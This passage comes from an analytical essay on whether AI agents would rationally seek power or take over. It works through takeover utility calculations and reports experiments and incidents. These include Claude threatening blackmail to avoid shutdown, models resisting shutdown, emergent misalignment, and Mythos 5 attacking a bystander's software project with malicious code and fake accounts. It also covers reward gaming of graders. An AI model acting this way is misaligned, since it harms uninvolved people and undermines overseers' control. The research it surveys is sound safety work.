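A small calculation supports him. Suppose the computers are worth an extra 0.15 to the machine, and its attitude to acquiring them adds 0.5, nothing or −0.5, with equal probability. It takes them in two cases out of three. If its attitude adds only 0.1, nothing or −0.1, it always takes them. Such attitudes make power less attractive to some agents, but as long as they are as likely to be positive as negative, the benefit still makes an agent more likely than not to seek power. The argument fails if machines are more likely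 to be averse to power than attracted to it, and people who train machines may well try to make them so.

### Whether trained goals resemble random draws

None of these theorems gives a reason to think that real machines have randomly drawn goals. Tarsney says he hasn't argued for this, and that future agents may have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, though he thinks it fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

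CoinRun is evidence against the random choice that Krakovna and Kramar assume. If training had left the agent with arbitrary preferences about states it had never seen, it could have headed almost anywhere when the researchers moved the coin. Instead it ran to the end of the level, where its reward had always been. It had learned a wrong goal that closely resembled the right one. Resemblance plays no role in the theorems, but it seems to be a large part of how trained systems extend their goals to new situations.

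Thorstad reports a similar case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes should become rarer and smaller as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He also thinks simple game-playing agents are poor evidence about language models, which can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. The first claim is plausible for small mistakes about familiar tasks. Wider training is less reassuring about how a system would act if it could take control, because developers can't safely give it a real opportunity to do so.

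The key collector also shows that an agent shaped by training is not necessarily safer than one drawn at random. It came to value a resource for its own sake because the resource had been useful in training. If more capable systems learned to value money or computers in the same way, they would seek power more often than randomly drawn agents do. Training that consistently rewarded systems for accepting correction could make them seek power less often.

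The theorems are more useful for estimating what happens when training fails in an arbitrary way. Suppose training makes a machine rank shutdown above the mine, the workshop and the library 95 times in 100, and leaves it with an arbitrary ranking the other five times. Three-quarters of the failures, or about 3.75 per cent of all machines, would then avoid shutdown. The figure would be higher if failures tended to resemble the key collector, and lower if most resembled Thorstad's example of a system that only slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

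## When seeking some power becomes seeking domination

A machine could avoid shutdown without ruling anyone, for example by copying itself to another computer or by doing its work so well that nobody wants to switch it off. To conclude that it would seize control of humanity, we have to show that it would seek much more power than this, despite what it would have to risk or give up to get it.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

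Thorstad divides the reasoning into three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** there are several things, such as power, that would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

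An AI that rents extra computers to finish a job is some evidence for Goal Pursuit, but hardly any for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Defenders of the stronger claim often argue that people will build misaligned AI systems and that such systems would disempower humanity in pursuit of their goals. Thorstad replies that nearly any system will be misaligned to some degree, and that only severe kinds of misalignment would lead to catastrophe. One is "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent cares much less than it should about disempowering humanity. Another is "rapid swamping", in which the agent cares about that harm, but values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

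Swamping can happen even when an agent's aversion looks strong. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000,000. It would still take over if this were certain to bring it two million extra paperclips. If instead the total value it placed on paperclips could never exceed 1,000, no number of them would be enough to make it take over.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme goals in systems that understand language well. In Stuart Russell's example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, it said no, because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that a language model won't misread the request as a crude program might, but weaker evidence about what the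 model would do if it had the chance, since an amoralist could give the same answer.

### What a rational takeover requires

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith asks when it would be rational for an AI to "go rogue", that is, to seek power in ways its makers did not intend and that cause problems. He describes conditions on the agent's abilities, the structure of its goals and its overall incentives.

The agent has to be able to compare plans and choose one, and its behaviour has to come from this planning. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effects on the world. The agent also has to stick to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. Finally, it has to consider going rogue. Many employees never think about embezzling money and would reject the idea if they did. An AI would be less reassuring if it had merely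 overlooked a plan it would have liked, because people's safety would then depend on a very intelligent system continuing to overlook it.

The agent must care at least a little about what happens in the world over a period long enough for it to gain power and then use it. A machine that only wants to follow its timetable does not meet this condition.

Even an agent that meets all these conditions will go rogue only if its best plan for doing so is better, by its own standards, than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on four things:

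- Satisfaction: how much she likes her present job and salary.
- Ambition: how much she wants $10 million for a life on the run.
- Inhibition: how much she minds lying and stealing.
- Failure aversion: how much she wants to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith expects developers to build AI systems that meet the conditions on abilities and goals, or come close, because customers want assistants that can carry out long, complicated tasks. He is much less sure that going rogue would be worthwhile for such systems, even superintelligent ones. He admits he left this part of the argument too vague in some of his earlier work.

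### How likely success would have to be

Suppose a takeover has a utility of 1 for an agent if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected utility of attempting it is also *p*. The agent should therefore attempt it only if *p* is higher than the utility it expects from leaving people in control. An agent that already expects 0.8 needs a success chance above 80 per cent, while one that expects 0.1 needs a chance above 10 per cent. Two agents with the same abilities and ambition can therefore act differently if one expects more utility from leaving people in control.

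Now suppose the agent also dislikes taking over, which lowers its utility by 0.3 whether or not it succeeds. The agent that expects 0.1 now needs a success chance above 40 per cent. The agent that expects 0.8 would need more than 110 per cent, so it will never try. Failure might also be worse than 0, for example if people would retrain the agent to work against its present goal. The table gives the chance of success each agent needs if failure is worth 0 or −1.

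| | Agent that expects 0.8 | Agent that expects 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure worth 0, no aversion | 80% | 10% |
| Failure worth 0, aversion of 0.3 | Never attempts it | 40% |
| Failure worth −1, no aversion | 90% | 55% |
| Failure worth −1, aversion of 0.3 | Never attempts it | 70% |

Greater ability can raise an agent's chance of success above any threshold below 100 per cent. It also makes how bad failure would be matter less. But it doesn't automatically remove an aversion to the act, and it might make the agent more satisfied with peaceful work by letting it achieve more that way.

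Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes an agent so powerful that it could take over very easily and by many routes. Such an agent has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that it doesn't mind taking. Any advantage it sees in having taken over is then enough to motivate it. Whether a less powerful agent would try to take over also depends on how satisfied it is, what it is unwilling to do and how much it could lose.

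### Goals that are almost achieved

A modest goal raises the threshold for attempting a takeover because the agent can get nearly everything it wants without one. Suppose Bostrom's machine, which wants exactly 32 paperclips, is 99.9 per cent certain that it has 32 and could reach 99.99 per cent only by controlling the whole world. If it would lose the paperclips in a failed takeover, it should attempt one only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 1,100.

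This protection weakens as the machine becomes more capable. If its chance of failure were one in a million, it would do better to take over, even though it would gain almost nothing. But even if it were certain to succeed, an aversion to taking over worth just 0.001 would stop it. A slight aversion can therefore restrain an agent with a modest goal, while an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might need a very strong one.

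### Impatience and the threat of shutdown

Carlsmith points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computers useful but not have time to hack into them. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates how patient an agent would have to be for a takeover to be worthwhile. In his model, the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step, but people may shut it down at any step, after which it gets nothing. It can instead give up one step's reward, and accept any other losses from the takeover, to run forever without interference.

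| Value of each step relative to the one before | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of taking over, before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 50.25 | 99 |
| 90% | 10% | 5.26 | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.33 | 1 |

The most patient agent would take over if the other losses from doing so were less than 48.75. The least patient agent would not take over even if there were no other losses, although people have a 50% chance of shutting it down at each step.

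Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation by default, unless its values or human institutions prevent it. But he assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the most patient agent would need about a 51 per cent chance of success to choose confrontation, even if the attempt had no other downside. The agent in his model also can't make shutdown less likely by peaceful means, such as showing people that it is safe.

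The model does show that much can depend on how people treat an AI. If the chance of shutdown fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, cooperating would be worth about 91 to the most patient agent, and taking over would be worth only about 8. In their replies to critics of a paper on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly think a desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems, took the products of their labour and frustrated most of their goals. Better treatment would give an AI more to lose, but promising never to switch it off would also remove a safeguard against an AI that wanted power for some other reason.

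Distrust can lead either people or an AI to attack even though, like Hobbes's farmer, they would rather be left in peace. In Saklakov's account, people who expect an AI to gain from a takeover have a reason to shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has more reason to act quickly.

Impatience offers less protection against a faster agent. If an AI could take over in an afternoon and use its new power by the evening, a week-long task would give it plenty of time. Carlsmith doubts that companies have much commercial reason to build AI systems that plan over an unlimited future, but some customers will want help growing a business over five years. Training could also produce longer horizons by accident, for instance if an AI took "harmlessness" to mean minimising harm even in the distant future. And impatience need not stop an agent that has already begun to expand. Bostrom notes that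 an agent that cares less about gains in the far future also cares less about the downsides it will face then.

### Caution about risk

Most people would not stake a comfortable life on an even chance of ruling the world. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be similarly cautious. Suppose a misaligned AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive than attempting a takeover, and it might not believe them.

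The offer could be tiny if each extra dollar mattered much less to the AI than the one before. Forethought uses the following utility function, where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

On this scale, $100 has a utility of about 0.63, $400 about 0.98, and the whole universe at most 1. A 50 per cent chance of taking over therefore has an expected utility of about 0.5. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay it, an offer of $394 is better than trying to take over, because 0.51 × 0.981 is slightly more than 0.5. Spread over time, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

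This works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. If it put its chance of taking over at 60 per cent and its chance of being paid at 51 per cent, no sum would be enough, because even unlimited wealth would have an expected utility of only 0.51. Forethought accepts that caution won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. It hopes people can make deals with earlier, less confident systems, which could admit to being misaligned or help make later systems safe.

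Researchers have begun to work on the training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes giving a model a short set of first-person statements, including one that money and computing power have steeply diminishing value for it. The examples favour a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100, but a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5, so that the model doesn't simply learn to prefer certainty. Forethought acknowledges that an AI that is cautious with small sums might not be cautious about taking over the world. But the training doesn't have to be precise. An AI whose risk aversion was 10,000 times weaker by the same measure would accept about $3.94 million, which could be a good bargain for a superintelligence's labour.

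### Rules and ways round them

An AI might also refuse to take over because doing so would break a rule it follows, such as a rule against lying or killing. But the rule may no longer prevent a takeover once the AI becomes more capable, even if the AI is just as committed to it. If a weak AI could take over only by hacking into data centres, a firm rule against hacking would stop it. A stronger AI might have twenty other ways to take over that involve no hacking, or nothing it counts as hacking. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

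Carlsmith thinks the problem may be manageable if developers have good control over an AI's inhibitions. They could teach it not to take over, and also not to lie, manipulate people, hack anything or do anything people would disapprove of at the time. An aversion to ruling should be harder to get around than an aversion to particular methods, because every route to domination ends in ruling. It could still fail if the AI understood ruling too narrowly and thought, for example, that controlling everyone's electricity didn't count.

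Developers can't solve this by making an AI averse to all power, because an AI that runs a company has to hire people, spend money and win customers from competitors. It has to distinguish the power its job requires from the power its employers never meant it to have. Carlsmith recommends shaping an agent's options as well as its motives. Societies do both with crime when they try to make it difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

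### Trade and rivals

Trade with people can make a takeover less attractive by giving an agent more to lose. Suppose a failed takeover is worth 0 to an AI and a successful one is worth 1. If the AI could expect 0.3 by working alone under human control and 0.7 by also trading with people, trade raises the chance of success it needs to make a takeover worthwhile from 30 to 70 per cent. But people may have less to offer a more capable AI. In the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn the matter in their bodies into better trading partners.

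Rivals can deter an agent from seeking domination by making failure more likely and its consequences worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept a critic's point that countries seek power without always destroying their competitors. But they note that deterrence requires roughly comparable power, so people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Other AI systems might be able to deter it. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligent AI to appear in a world that already contains many slightly weaker AIs, some of them guarding the new one.

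These systems might cooperate against people, but having to share the gains would make this less attractive. Suppose five AIs would equally split a takeover worth 1, so that each gets 0.2 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If each expects 0.1 from working peacefully, they would gain from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If each expects 0.3 from working peacefully, they should refuse even if success is certain. Sharing would deter them less if they are copies of one model with the same goals for the world, because none would mind which copy was in charge. Systems from different companies might also share faults if the companies trained them in similar ways.

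Rivals make domination by a single agent less likely, but they may not make people safe. Cappelen and colleagues compare a world with one superintelligent AI to a world with many. Suppose each AI has a 30 per cent chance of sharing human values. With one AI, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. With many, about 30 per cent of them will be on humanity's side, and if all the AIs bargain, humanity might keep about 30 per cent of the resources. A cautious person would prefer this to the gamble with one AI. But if the AIs fought instead of bargaining, humanity could end up with much less, and the hostile AIs might find it easy to kill people while the friendly ones were still fighting.

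### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that power becomes most attractive when an agent could get nearly all of it. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about outcomes can't be in a better position than this, whatever it wants, and power that falls slightly short is almost as good.

Suppose a successful takeover would let an agent give any one of three outcomes a 98 per cent chance, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, success is worth 0.985, and suppose failure is worth 0. If the agent would otherwise face an equal chance of each outcome, which is worth 0.5, it should attempt the takeover when its chance of success is above about 51 per cent. If it already expects 0.95 without a takeover, its chance of success must be above about 96 per cent.

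Tarsney thinks near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had large downsides. In a world like ours, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power often means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is generally useful may then be of relatively little help in predicting what an agent will do. On his argument, domination is a serious possibility for an agent that has a good chance of achieving it and no strong aversion to it, but not for every agent that wants more computing resources.

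Power in Tarsney's sense also need not require anyone else to lose out. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each defer if another suggested different toppings. Each friend has absolute power over the order, but nobody dominates the others, since any of them could start to object. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one friend could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it.

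Tarsney leaves open when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. Conflicting goals are one cause, but a wish for certainty could be another. A machine that calculates digits of pi could share the solar system with people who want to live on Earth if it accepted a small risk that they would interfere one day. To remove that risk entirely, it would need control over them that they could never check or escape, which would be domination even if it never gave them an order.

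### Harm without any wish to rule

An agent that didn't care about people might destroy them even if it had no reason to rule them. Bostrom observes that humans could threaten such an agent and are certainly physical resources. Soares develops this argument for an AI completely indifferent to humanity. The AI could use the energy in living things to work faster. If it captured the sun's energy instead, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a dangerous rival, so killing them could be easier than watching them forever.

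In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that a takeover could easily kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer to 50 per cent than 99. He estimates that killing everyone would gain the AI only a trillionth to a billionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Another commenter adds that providing several AI guards for every human being would also take very few resources. If these estimates are roughly right, even slight concern for people would lead an AI to spare them, though slight dislike might lead it to kill them. Christiano thinks slight concern is quite plausible, because minds often have untidy preferences and people spend far more than a trillionth of their wealth on things they hardly care about.

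Soares replies that his argument is only about an AI with no concern for people. He thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a little, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that valued beings similar to humans might replace humans with a version it preferred, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. This is a good reason not to count on slight concern, but it doesn't show that such concern is unlikely. The less an AI would have to give up to spare people, the less concern it would need.

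Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is a more likely cause of human extinction than indifference. The winner of a peaceful expansion would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but in a conflict the same delay could make one side lose the war. An AI that would gladly have kept the Earth habitable might then strip it for resources because its rival was about to do the same.

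## What tests of AI systems show

Researchers can put an AI system in a situation where power would be useful and watch what it does. In such tests, some systems have made threats, deceived people or resisted shutdown. This behaviour has at least four possible explanations:

- Means-end reasoning: the system works out that power would help it achieve a goal.
- Learned character: the system acts like a kind of person or machine that it knows from its training text, or that its developers taught it to imitate.
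- Rewards in training: similar behaviour earned rewards during training, so the system repeats it.
- Ambiguous instructions: the system does what it takes its user to want, but the user wanted something else.

When an AI system seeks power in a test, its behavior is direct evidence about whether rationality leads to seeking power only if it results from means-end reasoning. If a chatbot demands obedience because it is imitating a villain, that reflects its training text and isn't evidence of what a rational agent would do.

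Experimenters can distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an agent has to sort a million photographs and rents extra computers without permission. If it stops renting them when they would no longer speed up the work, it probably rented them because it reasoned that they would help with the task. If it keeps renting them, the cause is more likely a learned character or a habit from training. If it stops once the user explains that the budget is fixed, it may have misunderstood the job.

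The explanations can also overlap. An obedient agent that reasons well will stop renting computers when the user mentions the budget, because its goal is to do what the user wants. Rewards in training can also give a system a goal that power would help it achieve.

### Whether larger models want more power

Writers who expect capable agents to become coherent would predict that more capable language models have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then looked for utilities that would predict each model's answers.

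Utilities predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclical. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent of sets. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

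The study also found signs of means-end reasoning. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points that could lead to either of two endings. One starting point might have a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and the other only 20 per cent. The larger the model, the more closely its preferences between starting points matched the chance that each would lead to an ending it liked.

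To measure the models' preferences about power, the researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and whether that power was coercive. Most models moderately preferred outcomes with non-coercive power, and this preference was no stronger in larger models. Larger models tended to have a strong preference against coercive power, though a few capable ones did not.

In the study, the liking for power did not grow with ability. It should have if intelligence by itself made power worth wanting, so this is modest evidence against the claim that rational agents want power for its own sake. The study is less informative about power as a means to other goals, because a model can rank ruling low and still accept some risk of ruling for a large enough gain.

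Learned character explains these results best. Different models' preferences became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training data overlaps. Developers also teach chatbots to disapprove of force. But the experiment can't distinguish a real aversion to coercion from knowledge of which answer people approve of. It also can't show whether the models have preferential gaps, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express one.

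One result does resemble Bostrom's prediction that agents will want to keep their goals. Presented with futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models disliked the reversal of strong preferences more than smaller models did, but the study didn't find that models actively resist such changes. Models could also have picked up this dislike from human writing, since people generally don't want to become someone with opposite values. All 23 models tested are much weaker than the best current ones.

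### Models that said AI should rule

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that chatbots sometimes said AI should enslave humans after extra training on examples in which an assistant supplies insecure computer code without warning the user. The examples weren't about power. The retrained models also sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported the effect in models from more than one company.

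One comparison helps to explain the effect. The researchers changed the users' requests in the examples so that each user asked for insecure code for a computer security lesson. The assistant's code stayed the same, but models trained on these examples did not turn hostile. What the examples implied about the assistant seems to have mattered. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too, but helping a teacher doesn't suggest malice.

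Models trained to write insecure code also said that AI should enslave people. This favours learned character over means-end reasoning as the explanation. A chatbot gains nothing by announcing such a view, and one that planned to act on it would have good reason to hide it. Training rewarded only the insecure code, and the talk of ruling seems to have come with the character the models learned.

Later work supports the idea that the training brought out a character that was already there. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they read test questions before any narrow training, and used it to partly predict how badly the models would answer each question afterwards. They also found that narrow training shifted this activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated test questions.

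Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting misalignment as broad but highly variable from one question to another. An agent with a lasting desire to rule would presumably be more consistent, at least when it had no reason to hide that desire. But a model that acted like a tyrant for only an hour while working as an agent could still do damage in that hour, even if it didn't want power before or afterwards.

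### Resisting shutdown

In a 2025 experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The model may have threatened blackmail because it reasoned that this could keep it running. It may also have been acting out a character learned from fiction. In thrillers, a looming deadline and a compromising secret often lead to blackmail, and a model trained on thousands of such stories could have learned this pattern. We can't tell from the threat alone which explanation is right, or what goal the model's continued operation would have served.

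Thorstad regards a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

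Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. The researchers had told the models to complete a task, and the models had no indication that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 67 per cent when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

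Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind clarified the strengthened instructions further. They told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by going on to the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained the shutdown by saying that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This explanation should have increased resistance in an agent that valued its own survival, but an agent that only wanted someone to solve the problems could accept it, as Russell's coffee robot could accept a replacement.

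These results favour the explanation that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous and they reasoned about what finishing the task required. The models behaved like the coffee robot when the task was their only clear instruction. Unlike the robot, most gave up the task when told that shutdown mattered more. Grok 4 seems to have given the task more weight than the others. Its training may be the reason, but the experiment can't confirm this.

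Thorstad adds that nobody stood to suffer serious harm in this experiment, that it used a single task, and that the persistent resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. He thinks most of the results for the others could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair when models have clear instructions, but people often give unclear ones. Without the clarification, the three most capable models resisted almost every time.

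### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 a model went much further than continuing with its maths problems, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 cases in 122 attempts, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

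The most serious case involved Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In one of them, it tried to reach its target through a software project that belonged to a real person unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

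In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to look for its cause. During long tasks, a model relies on a written summary of its earlier work. The original summary had misleadingly described real people with words such as "persona", so the researchers made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue.

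Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even when the summary contained all 16 additions. Yet once the summary contained more than about four, the model usually told investigators who questioned it separately that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the investigators added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

When asked, the model could work out what the attack would do, which suggests that it didn't simply misunderstand. A plain prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples, but information about the victim had no visible effect. One would expect this pattern from a system that gives great weight to its task, some weight to explicit rules and very little to bystanders.

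Misleading instructions better explain some similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

### Reasoning towards a convenient conclusion

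Mythos 5 often justified its attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for this conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The model sometimes also argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was in 2026, which was the actual year.

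All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, whether or not the evidence supports it. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

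If the agent bent its beliefs to suit its task, it was reasoning badly, and the incident is poor evidence about what a fully rational agent would do. A better reasoner would have recognised that the maintainer was real. It would then have stopped if its goals included his welfare, or attacked without making excuses if they didn't.

The agent's plan was still clearly a means to an end. It needed access, a person was blocking it, and it sought influence over him. This supports the claim that capable agents will sometimes seek unsanctioned power to complete a task. It provides very little evidence that they would seek domination, because the agent needed only one person to accept one piece of code and would not have needed him after it got the data.

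### Comparing models of different ability

The investigators also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario included a permitted target and an opportunity to attack someone else instead. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not complete an attack. Anthropic makes the Opus and Mythos models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

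| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not completing one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
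| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but the score is more reassuring for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. Attempts became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The investigators think greater ability to get around obstacles may be part of the reason. In Carlsmith's terms, these models had a low chance of success rather than a strong inhibition.

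But ability can't be the whole explanation, because the rate fell from 60 per cent in Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent in the later Mythos 5.1. If greater ability made such attacks attractive to any agent, the newer version should not have nearly stopped making them. Something else about the models must have changed, probably their training.

The newer models may have become better behaved, or they may have stopped only because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Its attacks still went beyond what its instructions allowed.

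The study measures models' willingness to attack outsiders during cybersecurity exercises, which is narrower than a tendency to seek power. A model that scored zero could still gather money or influence in a business, where the opportunities are different and may be legal.

### Christiano's warning

The attack on the software project soon became part of a public warning by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

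Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover in the coming year is nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

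Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton supported the warning by arguing that such training gives AI systems an incentive to score highly on a task, not to help people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was the agent that responded to a human obstacle with lies and fake accounts.

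Training could teach a model to break rules without anyone intending it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model passes a training task 70 per cent of the time when it works honestly and 90 per cent of the time when it breaks a rule, but gets no credit if a grader notices the violation. If graders notice one violation in 20, breaking the rule earns credit in 85.5 per cent of attempts (0.9 × 0.95), so training will strengthen the habit. Graders would have to catch more than about 22 per cent of violations for honest work to earn credit more often.

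None of this requires rational agents to want power simply because they are rational. Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. But if training produces a system that wants high scores, or wants to finish its tasks no matter what, means-end reasoning gives it a reason to get around the people who could stop it.

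AISI's findings support the early part of this argument, since several models broke the limits of their task to complete it. They don't show that any model has a goal large or lasting enough to make ruling humanity worthwhile. Christiano's probabilities also depend on how quickly AI will improve and how well companies will control it, neither of which these experiments measured.

If his explanation is right and rewards cause the problem, developers should be able to reduce it by catching more of the cheating. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He is much less hopeful about superintelligence, and thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping it under control. A grader can penalise only the cheating it recognises, and a system far more intelligent than its graders might cheat in ways they would mistake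 for good work.
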